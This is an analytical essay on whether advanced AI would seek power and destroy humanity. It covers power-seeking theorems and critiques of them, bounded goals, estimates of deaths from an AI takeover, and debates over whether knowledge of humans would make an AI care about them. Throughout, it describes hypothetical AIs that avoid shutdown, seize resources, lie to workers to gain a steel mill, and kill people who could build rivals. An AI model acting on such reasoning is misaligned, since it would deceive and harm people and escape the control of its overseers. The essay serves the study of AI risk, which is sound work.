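Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single final outcome, such as shutdown, and the other keeps four different outcomes open. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we draw each outcome's value independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the five outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest value. The second action keeps the best outcome open with probability 4/5, so the agent avoids shutdown with that probability. If the second action keeps n outcomes open, the probability is n/(n + 1).

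The theorems don't require the values to be drawn independently. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 9 and the other four outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4. This agent shuts itself down. But there are 120 ways to assign those five numbers to the five outcomes, and shutdown receives the 9 in only 24 of them. In the other 96, again 4/5 of the total, the agent prefers to stay on. Turner and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of values favour the action with more options. A sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises this to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in its small example world.

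The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which programmers train a system by rewarding it. It has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

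Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite for a very patient agent. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

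The result about final outcomes applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so the rewards it gets along the way don't count. An agent that cares only about the next step has no such reason to keep its options open.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. The follow-up paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

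However, an agent can keep its options open without taking everything nearby, just as someone can renew a passport without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

The two sets of theorems support different parts of the argument. Turner and colleagues give a reason to expect that an agent with a random goal would rather not be shut down. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent indifferent to a region takes something from it when doing so is worthwhile and, in their example, takes nearly everything when each extra unit of energy keeps helping it achieve its goal. To conclude that an agent with a random goal would leave the Earth empty, one still has to assume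 that more matter would keep helping it achieve that goal.

### What the critics dispute

Bostrom's thesis moves from "power would help" to "agents will pursue power". Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And the argument for catastrophe needs more still, namely that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks the theorems fail to show this, and raises five challenges:

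- Premise shifting: the theorems prove something other than what the argument needs, such as that agents avoid shutdown.
- The wise fool problem: the agents are clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the models make their minds too simple to weigh reasons against doing so.
- Designer neutrality: the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent.
- Threat durability: an easy technical fix might remove the danger.
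- Amorality: many of the agents in the models lack moral understanding or motivation.

Premise shifting is a fair complaint about Turner's theorems, for the reasons above. It is a weaker complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem when the subject is an indifferent AGI, because their theorem is about exactly that kind of agent. Thorstad answers that we already knew an agent with no concern for people wouldn't treat them well, and that the argument should cover agents that do care. For the Bit Universe, he notes that designers would choose the weight of the human region and could make it large. The agent would then move resources into the region, not out of it. But a large weight helps people only if the agent scores their region by what they want, and a designer can get that wrong.

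Designer neutrality accurately describes a random AGI, but perhaps not one that was carefully designed. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he thinks it is no accident that these values aren't reversed. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her. This argument is convincing about a person with an upbringing, and perhaps about an AGI whose makers trained it with care, but a random AGI had nothing like an upbringing.

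Amorality works in a similar way. A random AGI might fully understand that killing everyone is wrong, but this would affect its behavior only if its utility function gave that fact some weight. Thorstad grants that someone could argue for such a gap between understanding and motivation, and asks for that argument. The orthogonality thesis and the complexity of human values make a reasonable case when nobody chose the goal, but if somebody tried to get the goal right, the case has to come from evidence about how such attempts go.

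Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this in their paper. They wrote that we should expect an *arbitrary* reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions, but that we also know designers usually try to specify a good one. In the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards in training would give an AI different internal goals, and that most reward settings would therefore produce power-seeking systems. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved.

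His most inventive objection, about threat durability, starts with a problem like the one with five outcomes but replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 16 states, the rest of the world still has four outcomes, and values are drawn independently, the best outcome is in Dreamland with probability 16/20, or 4/5. By the same reasoning that made the agent avoid shutdown, it now enters Dreamland. If agents would actually do this, we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep are much alike and value them about equally, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior, which also undermines the original result.

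The same difficulty arises in Bertrand's paradox, where the answer depends on how probability is distributed over the possibilities. But the Dreamland example does not affect the more direct argument about resources. A paperclip maximizer would stay out of Dreamland, however many sheep it could count there, because no one makes paperclips there.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, keeps the challenges of premise shifting and threat durability and adds one called "motivational inertness". An agent maximizes its own values, not the shuffled versions of them, so we learn little about what it will do from facts about the shuffled versions. Those facts matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled versions. Thorstad doubts that this is true of an intelligent agent with some capacity for moral learning and reasonable, if imperfect, training.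 The theorem is therefore, again, most relevant to a random AGI.

### Random desires and absolute power

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, gives Bostrom's thesis a purer test. He draws an agent's desires at random and asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than chance would. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds three such biases. The agent leans toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving its present desires, and toward choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence probably leads to catastrophe. (Even the bias toward preserving desires is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to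 preserve its goals, but the argument about resources needs only the goal that the agent has when it acts.)

A commenter argued to Gallow that the vast majority of random utility functions would make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what agents with random desires would do in that situation.

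Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "random". Gallow assumes that how well one world satisfies the agent's desires is independent of how well any other world does. For such an agent, a world with twice as many paperclips is as likely to be worse as better, so the agent has no particular use for matter. If random goals are instead short programs, as in Arbital's definition, many of them will count or measure something, and more resources usually help with that. Gallow's result shows that resource-seeking doesn't follow from rationality alone, but it leaves open how common resource-seeking would be among goals that are short programs.

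Other philosophers question how *strongly* an AI would want power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. An indifferent AGI places no value on the welfare of others, so it would lack this reason for restraint.

Christian Tarsney takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He thinks earlier theorems assumed too much about rewards and the situations agents face, so he uses decision trees and allows any utility function over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance about the goal, he treats every reassignment of the same utilities to different outcomes as equally likely. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but that it may be of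 limited use for prediction, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, money might make some outcomes possible and an army others, and an agent might have good reason to choose either.

The difficulty shrinks as the agent's power becomes absolute. Suppose that one option lets the agent bring about any of the five outcomes in the earlier example, and every other option closes off at least one of them. Whatever values the agent's goal assigns to the five outcomes, the unrestricted option is at least as good as any other. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the kind of agent the argument about nearby resources is about. But an agent that can choose any outcome can still choose one in which people survive, and whether it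 does depends on how its utility function ranks a world with people in it against one in which it has used their matter and energy for something else.

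## Whether a low maximum or slight concern for humans would prevent this

The argument that an AGI would use up everything nearby depends on its goal having no maximum within reach and including no protection for humans. But the goal might be small, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, or it might require enormous resources and still include a little concern for the people living where those resources are.

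### Making sure of the millionth paperclip

Suppose an AGI's utility is 1 if it has made exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. A single factory could make that many. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the AGI might keep acquiring resources anyway, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false.

The utility can't go above 1, but the AGI maximizes *expected* utility, which here is the probability that there are one million paperclips. Say the first count leaves a 1 percent chance of error, and each recount cuts that chance by 90 percent. Expected utility then rises from 0.99 to 0.999, then to 0.9999. The gains soon become tiny, but stopping gains nothing. If better sensors and bigger computers would make the count slightly more certain, the AGI has a reason to build them, and eventually it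 uses farmland to do so. A smaller target doesn't help, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, makes the same argument about an AGI that wants only ten paperclips.

Someone who buys an expensive watch could spend a fortune checking that it's real, but people don't do this because they want other things too, and the checking would use up the money for them. Bostrom's argument depends on an agent with one goal, unlimited time and nothing to lose by checking, and designers could try to change each of these conditions.

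Telling the AGI to stop when it is 99 percent sure might not prevent this. An agent that accepts any result above a threshold is called a "satisficer", and in the example it would stop after the first count. But the threshold only determines which plans are acceptable. Running one factory would make the AGI 99 percent sure, and so would taking over a country's entire steel industry. Unless something else makes the AGI prefer the modest plan, it could choose either.

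Another option is to subtract utility for each action the AGI takes. If the penalty is 0.001 per recount, one recount is worthwhile because it adds 0.009, but the next would add only 0.0009, so the AGI stops. This works if the penalty includes the harm that people care about. If it includes only the AGI's electricity bill, the AGI might cover someone's field with solar panels to save money.

A time limit can also help, though the wording matters. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would be irrational because it would delay the milk. But after delivering the milk, the AGI could still turn the Earth into computers to check that it had done so. The goal "deliver the milk within the next ten minutes" is safer because, once the ten minutes are over, checking can't change whether the AGI succeeded.

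A repeating goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, might be fairly safe for a different reason. If the AGI seized the Earth to recheck this year's count, people might fight back and stop it from making next year's paperclips. After a few thousand recounts, being stopped is surely more likely than a mistake in the count. But this reasoning only holds if seizing the Earth is risky for the AGI.

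### When more resources aren't worth the risk

The effect of risk is easier to see with a formula. Let r be the resources that an agent holds, and let its utility be

U(r) = r/(r + k)

where k is the amount of resources that gives it a utility of 0.5. As r grows, U gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, so the agent always prefers more. At r = 99k, U is 0.99.

Suppose this agent could try to seize power. The attempt would succeed with probability 0.98, and failure would leave the agent with nothing. Even if success brought unlimited resources, the attempt would be worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The agent's 99k is already worth 0.99, so it would decline.

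An agent with U(r) = r values the attempt at 0.98 × m × r, where m is the factor by which success would multiply its resources. This is more than r whenever m is above 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so the agent will risk everything it has for a gain of slightly more than 2 percent.

The commenter in the 2012 thread who said that people were at risk unless the AI's utility function had a "(rather low) maximum" was only roughly right, because the risk depends on how much the agent still has to gain compared with what it could lose. The one-million-paperclip goal can lead an AGI to take everything even though it has a maximum. An agent with the goal r/(r + k) may leave everyone else's property alone, although it can never reach a maximum.

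This restraint is fragile. If the attempt succeeds with probability 0.999 and would multiply the agent's resources by a hundred, success gives a utility of about 0.9999, and the attempt has an expected utility of about 0.9989. That is more than the agent's present 0.99, so it seizes power. In general, the agent is sure to decline only if the probability of success is no higher than its present utility. An AGI far more capable than humanity might face almost no risk of failure, in which case its bounded goal would not stop it from seizing power.

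The agent also has to be well off already. At r = k its utility is only 0.5, and it would accept the original gamble for a gain of about 4 percent. An AGI that starts in one data centre might have an r equal to k or lower. If k is the size of a galaxy, the AGI will gamble almost exactly as if its utility were r.

Doing nothing can be risky as well. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that people will shut the agent down and take its resources if it leaves them in charge. Then staying put is worth 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.960, and the agent will try to seize power even if success would leave it with only half of what it has now. (Half is 49.5k, which has a utility of about 0.980, and 0.98 times that is just under 0.961.)

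Some people on LessWrong have wondered whether a cautious AGI might be worse for us than a reckless one. An agent with U(r) = r would keep taking the 98 percent gamble, and after a hundred rounds it would have only a 13 percent chance of having anything left. A more cautious agent prepares until it is almost sure to win. But a reckless AGI could do terrible damage when it loses. One reply imagined an AGI building a device with a 20 percent chance of allowing faster-than-light travel and an 80 percent chance of destroying the universe.

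### Goals about actions

All of the goals so far score outcomes. A LessWrong post argued that an agent can maximize a utility function without "eating the world", because a utility function can also score the agent's actions. In its example, a trading program, A, is designed only to maximize profit. A second program scores 1 for copying A when A would do something legal, 1 for making no trade when A would do something illegal, and 0 for anything else. If the second program considers only the score of its next action, it trades as well as A does within the law and gains nothing by breaking into a bank.

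The obvious criticism is that the important question is which agents people will build, since nobody doubted that such functions exist. The post's author imagined Yudkowsky arguing that agents with goals about the whole world are easier to train and more competitive, and that AIs will tend to build such agents once they do the research themselves. It is certainly easier to give a program feedback on its daily profit than on whether each trade was legal, since courts are slow.

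The author thought the extra cost might be bearable. Developers could train the profit-seeking program first, then train an imitator to copy it except when it breaks a rule, which would take two training runs instead of one. Companies would also have commercial reasons to want law-abiding agents. But the author conceded that these reasons weaken as AI approaches superintelligence. The original program might be too dangerous to train at all, the imitator might deceive the people who check whether it follows the rules, and companies in a race might not want to pay for the second run.

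These proposals are much more useful to a careful designer than to someone hoping that a random AGI will be harmless. If we draw goals at random from short computer programs, a low maximum is fairly common, because r/(r + k) takes hardly more code than r, but a rule against breaking the law is rare, because the program would have to define the law.

### What it would cost to leave people alive

An AGI with an unlimited goal might still spare people if it cared about them slightly. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares first considered an AGI that was truly indifferent to people. He thought it would kill everyone, for the reasons about resources described in the previous section. He added that it could do this without touching anyone's body, by surrounding the sun with solar collectors and letting the Earth freeze.

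Soares also considered the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. He answered that we don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something we want more, and that the number of horses fell dramatically when cars arrived. The remaining horses are there mostly because some people like horses. An AGI that liked having humans around would spare us too, but he thought getting an AGI to care about us even a tiny bit was almost as hard as giving it good goals.

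Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should have estimated how much an AGI would lose by sparing humans. He guessed that killing them would gain it only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from keeping the Earth habitable during the AGI's expansion, which would probably delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting the environment or on honouring gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano concluded that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more than the extra resources.

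Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) accepts that an AGI would lose little by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth. The planet blocks about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light, so the AGI would give up only that share of the energy. But he argues that it wouldn't spare Earth merely because the loss is small, just as Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, wouldn't give you $77.18 merely because he can afford it.

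Yudkowsky and Christiano are answering different people. Yudkowsky's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AGI would spare us just because doing so would take few resources, since a paperclip maximizer still prefers the extra paperclips. But Arnault presumably gives $77 to something, and Christiano asks whether an AGI would have any reason at all to give us a similarly small share of its resources.

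### Slight preferences and small shares

An AGI that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily devote a slight share of its resources to them. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies, and sparing the Earth would mean giving up one of them. That galaxy is only a billionth of the total, but it contains a hundred billion stars. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend all your fruit money on peaches rather than setting aside 1 percent for apples.

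A limit on how much an AGI gains from more resources and a slight concern for humans might together lead it to spare the Earth, even if neither would alone. If the AGI's utility is the number of galaxies it uses plus a bonus w for sparing the Earth, it spares the Earth only if w is greater than 1, which means that it values us more than a whole galaxy. If its utility is instead G/(G + k) + w, where G is the number of galaxies and k is one million, giving up one of a billion galaxies lowers the first term by only about one trillionth, so it spares the Earth if w is greater than that.

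Ryan Greenblatt, who defends a view close to Christiano's in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), replied to the fruit objection that caring, as he meant it, was a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, no matter how much that share could accomplish. He thinks this is fairly natural, because even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. He agreed that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such reluctance, and a paperclip maximizer is that kind of AI.

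Greenblatt lists other ways in which a small motive could fail:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it far more than a billionth of what it wants.
- Several AIs are racing one another, and any that stops to protect humans loses a large share to its rivals.
- The AI never gets around to it, much as large organisations neglect cheap things that have little to do with their main work.

The AI might also spare people because others would reward it for doing so. It might meet aliens who value human survival, or it might reason about what distant civilizations would do in return, even if it can never contact them. Of the reasons proposed, only this one could sway a pure paperclip maximizer, since the reward could be paperclips. Soares agreed that an AGI might store records of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he would still say those people had died.

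### Humans who protect whales

*The AI design space near the FAI*, the unfinished post from 2012, treats human evolution as evidence of how likely an AGI is to care slightly about us. Humans became vastly more powerful than other animals in an evolutionarily short time, yet ended up protecting some of them. Greenpeace activists, for example, risk their lives to stop whaling ships. The post admits that people do immense damage to nature but blames this on our limited technology, and its author says they wouldn't eat a cow if they could grow its meat in a vat. The post argues that an AI with better technology could spare other creatures more easily, and would need to give very little to charity to be the best thing that ever happened to us.

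The author thought that this one example should "entirely invalidate" the idea that almost all AIs would destroy us. Another commenter replied that it's no use marvelling at how much the goals of "one example of a random intelligence" resemble our own, because we are the example. Humans will find human values when they look at themselves, however common or rare those values are among possible minds.

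This objection is strong but slightly overstated. A species that cared nothing for other animals could also build AIs and wonder whether they would spare it, so our concern for whales is some evidence. But it is only one case, and hardly a random one. As another reader pointed out, friendliness played some part in the evolution of social primates. Our ancestors lived in groups where cooperation was an advantage, and an AGI produced by a search for good problem-solvers would have no comparable history.

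A commenter on the 2012 post doubted that leaving complex living systems alone is a universal human value, since few people share Greenpeace's priorities. The author replied that most people do give wildlife some weight, though much less than Greenpeace does, and that a small weight would be enough when preservation takes few resources. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from December 2025, likewise suggests that humans show a very small amount of kindness to many species, but notes that we also drove our closest competitors extinct.

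Greenblatt thinks it more likely than not that an AI would be at least slightly kind to people, even if its developers made little effort to ensure it. He notes that humans give some weight to what other intelligent beings want. One commenter on his notes expected most AIs to prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, because humans are central to their training data, but doubted that the AIs would give up a solar system's worth of computing for humans. Another commenter put the chance that an AI would have any reason to keep humans around at 10 to 15 percent at most, mostly because of possible deals with aliens. This commenter thought that an AI trained well enough to really care about people probably wouldn't take over, and that one that took over with a distorted version of that care would be far more likely to fill its computers with crude imitations of people telling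 it "amazing work" all day than to keep real people around.

### What a slight preference would favour

Even if sparing humans took few resources, an AI with some preference about humans might want something other than leaving living people free. In his reply to Christiano, Soares said he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved copy. He compared this with people who want to preserve nature but also dislike the suffering of wild animals. They might redesign nature until the animals no longer suffered, and the animals might not recognize the result as preservation.

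An AI might have other slight preferences. One trained as a personal assistant might want a planet full of rewarding work for personal assistants. One that valued obedience to the law might want as many law-abiding creatures as possible, and they need not be human. If slight preferences are strong enough to save people, they are also strong enough to produce these outcomes. Some of them would keep people alive in conditions they would hate, which is the danger of a near miss.

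Greenblatt replied that an AI could do strange things with the Earth, such as letting the oceans boil, and still keep people alive, since moving them into shelters would take few resources. It could also scan people's brains and run them as software, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources, though he counts this as death if the person wouldn't agree to it after thinking it over. He considers it fairly natural for an AI to respect what existing people want. His critics think that very few of the many ways of being slightly kind would include this.

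### Humans as a threat

An AGI could also have a reason to kill people other than to use their matter. Soares pointed out that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thought killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

Christiano thought this was plausible for a weak AI but not for a very powerful one. Even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources and leave humans with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously inconveniencing it. Another commenter added that an AGI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human, since they wouldn't need many resources compared with the food and energy a human needs anyway.

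The danger is therefore greatest when the AGI is strong enough to win but not yet secure. During that period, killing people might determine whether it wins, and a tiny preference for their survival would barely affect its choice. Greenblatt found human coups somewhat reassuring because they usually kill a small fraction of the population. Critics replied that the leaders of a coup want people to rule over, while an AI might have no use for them. He answered that mass killing could also provoke a stronger response, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might do better to wait.

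### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate what would happen to people if AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions took over. He gave about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. After adjusting for AIs that care more than slightly, he arrived at a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He added about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5 for the takeover itself. In total, he estimated about a 25 percent chance of extinction and expected about half of the people alive to die on average.

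In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin thought such middling outcomes were unlikely. He expected that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would then either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compared this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubted that a rogue AI would calmly weigh galaxies against human lives, since present systems that defy people often seem confused or malicious. He estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average.

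*Quick polls on AGI doom* asked a different question, about the chance of mass loss of life given AGI, whether or not AIs take over. The median answer was 15 percent, but only 12 people responded.

Nobody can check these numbers against a record of past takeovers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Forecasters' own figures also change considerably. One commenter on Soares's post put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, soon said it felt more like a third, and later changed it to 20 percent.

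The estimates also concern AIs that companies train on human writing and test on human users, and they are hopeful partly because of the idea that such an AI would pick up some concern for people. A random AGI has no such training. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone dies if AIs have effectively all the power, don't care about humans, and have no outside incentive to spare them.

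## Whether real projects escape the argument by building in knowledge of humans

Ben Goertzel thought the argument about random minds was irrelevant to what he and others proposed, because nobody was trying to build a random mind. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he recalled making this objection to Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a guest lecturer in a course he co-taught at Rutgers University in 2010. By his account, Salamon claimed that a superhuman AGI built without a theory of Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity, and she defended the claim with the argument about random minds. Goertzel came to call her claim the Scary Idea.

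They proposed giving an AGI a goal system that looks friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, though one more inclined than a human mind to choose its actions rationally. People would then raise it with care and make it part of society. Goertzel's own system, OpenCog, was perhaps half finished. He expected the finished version to be like an idiot savant child that would learn from its teachers how to deal with the world.

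Salamon fell back on the point that the risk was above zero and the stakes were high. Goertzel, who had been through the same argument with five other people from the institute, asked it to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details.

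Goertzel's objection combines three claims about the AGI that a real project would build:

- It will represent humans, which means that it will contain detailed knowledge of what people are like and what they want.
- It will interact with humans, because people will teach it and work with it.
- It will therefore come to value humans.

The claim that real projects will build in knowledge of humans is plausible, since a machine that can't model people is of little use to them. But a paperclip maximizer would also study people once they got in its way, so this knowledge doesn't distinguish a friendly AGI from an unfriendly one.

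An AI is also likely to interact with people, but the effect of that interaction depends on how the AI is built. A commenter on *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, a LessWrong post about giving an AI something like a human childhood, gave the example of a rock raised in a loving family, which would just sit there. A child's brain turns affection and scolding into lasting changes in what the child wants, but the commenter pointed out that an AI learns nothing from its surroundings until somebody specifies how to turn events into rewards or penalties. Goertzel's plan for a caring upbringing therefore still depends heavily on whoever designs the learner.

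### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

A con man who has spent a month befriending a lonely widower may know what the man wants better than the widower's children do. He knows which stories make the widower laugh, which fears to mention and when to bring up the investment, and he uses this knowledge to empty the widower's bank account.

In the formula for expected utility, knowledge of people improves the probabilities P(o | a) but doesn't change the utilities U(o), so an AI can learn what people want without becoming more concerned for them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wants a steel mill that would let it make a million paperclips. When it knows little about people, it gives an open seizure a 50 percent chance of success. After studying them, it realizes that the workers would fight, which lowers the chance to 10 percent, and that a false promise of higher pay would have a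 90 percent chance of winning them over. Lying now has an expected value of 900,000 paperclips and open seizure only 100,000, so it lies.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, explained the same gap using hunger as an example. People get hungry even when they know that a meal wouldn't serve the purpose hunger evolved for. Similarly, he wrote, an AGI's programming is what the AGI is, not a set of instructions it reads and interprets. He also wrote that if he found out he was a robot built to further a scientist's goals, he wouldn't want to rewrite his values to suit the scientist.

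Goertzel doubted that knowledge and goals can be separated so neatly in practice. His example was an AGI whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real mind would rely partly on implicit processes and might drift away from certain goals. He also thought that an intelligent system free to revise its top-level goals based on experience would be very unlikely to end up with this one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the institute had none to show that such a machine is possible.

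Earlier in the dialogue, Muehlhauser had used Omohundro's reasoning to argue that such a machine probably wouldn't decide to change its utility function, because a future in which it stopped making Mickey Mouses would be a failure by its present goal. Goertzel's point about drift avoids this objection, since drift doesn't require a decision, and Muehlhauser didn't pursue the subject. However, a mind that drifts away from making Mickey Mouses could end up with many other goals, and Goertzel's argument gives no reason to think that human welfare is a likely one.

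The human-like architecture is a better reason to expect concern for people. One reader of the dialogue noticed that the institute's supporters pictured every AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel's supporters pictured at least some as somewhat like people. Another thought that an AI designed on human-like principles would probably be human-like unless something went wrong. Someone replied that if something probably will go wrong, the AI probably won't be human-like.

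Understanding humans could plausibly lead a machine to care about them, through a mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To predict what an angry friend will do, a person lets part of themselves be angry and sees how they would behave. This works because the two brains have the same basic structure. A machine that understood people by partly feeling what they feel might well be moved by their feelings. But a builder would have to know which features of the brain produce this effect and reproduce them. Even in humans the effect is unreliable, since bullies can be very good at sensing what will hurt.

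### Sotala's eight premises

Sotala thought Goertzel's complaint was valid. In 2012 he posted a draft reply, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, that does without random minds altogether. It argues that an AGI built and raised exactly as Goertzel proposed would still have a very large chance of being unfriendly. There are eight premises, which Sotala numbered from 0:

0. At some point, the AGI's goals and behaviour will no longer be under our control.
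1. It doesn't matter whether the AGI understands what we wanted if that understanding doesn't guide its actions in the right way.
2. To give it an understanding that does, we need some way of defining our intentions.
3. We also need to define the concepts that make up those intentions.
4. The AGI may exploit any difference between its concepts and ours, and the results are likely to be catastrophic.
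5. Common-sense concepts are complicated, and most of them have no fully satisfactory definition.
6. Even if the AGI seems to learn our concepts, it will most likely mislearn them unless it has human inductive biases.
7. Its concepts will probably be opaque to us, so we can't check them properly.

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer one generalization over another when both fit the examples. A child who hears people call a poodle, a beagle and a terrier "dogs" takes the word to mean a kind of animal rather than "animals I met before Friday", though both meanings fit.

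The premise that understanding is irrelevant unless it guides action is the strongest of the eight, for the reasons that the con man and the steel mill illustrate. The weakest, as Sotala wrote it, is the one about exploiting *any* difference. An AGI that counts tree stumps as chairs has a different concept of a chair from most people's, but the difference is harmless. Sotala suggests that an AGI with a different definition of "time" might end up destroying humanity. This is plausible, because an AGI told to keep people safe for a long time might consider the job finished after a minute if it measured time in its own computing steps. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the makers will overlook at least one difference that matters this much, and that the AGI will search hard enough to find the situations in which it matters.

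The premise about inductive biases is also weak as a reply to Goertzel. He proposed a human-like architecture, which might supply some of the biases that the premise assumes are missing. Sotala could answer that a "roughly" human-like architecture isn't close enough, but he would then need evidence about how close it has to be, and in 2012 there was hardly any.

The premises about definitions are ambiguous, because a programmer can define a concept by writing it down or by training a system on examples. A critic in the comments pointed out that Google Maps understands "Take me to McDonald's" well enough, and that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson answers questions correctly without even a shallow grasp of the concepts. Another commenter thought a human travel agent would do much better than Google Maps, and that many of Watson's answers were bizarre. Neither program is a hard test. Google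 Maps, for example, chooses among existing routes to existing restaurants, so it couldn't shorten your journey by building a McDonald's closer to you.

The argument depends heavily on the premise about losing control. The commenter who had criticized Watson thought programmers would probably make an AGI ask humans for help in working out its own goals, and that the draft dealt with this inadequately. As long as people can correct the AGI, they can repair a mislearned concept, so it becomes a catastrophe only if they lose control before they find it.

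If the AGI's concepts are opaque, we can't know whether it is friendly. So Sotala's conclusion that it most likely isn't friendly must rest on the claims about mislearning and about exploiting differences, which are the two he most needed to strengthen.

Other readers disliked the whole approach. One, speaking as a theoretical computer scientist, complained that Sotala had numbered the paragraphs of an informal discussion without defining an AGI. Another doubted that anyone could formalize even a goal like making paperclips, in which case real AGIs might be messy networks that the argument doesn't cover. Sotala told a third critic that he hadn't meant to assume a utility function, and that a system with several conflicting instincts would also count.

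### The nanny and the dopamine drip

That third critic had asked why an AGI told to "make people happy" couldn't work out what we meant. Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) turned this question into a charge of incoherence. The title refers to a scenario in which a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Muehlhauser had described a similar scenario, in which a superintelligence finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this as the way to universal happiness, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

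Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard had already argued about a related case. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depends on a neural network trained to recognize smiling faces. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not rule out the microscopic faces if none showed one. He added that if the network did rule them out, the AI would still turn all available matter into smiling human faces.

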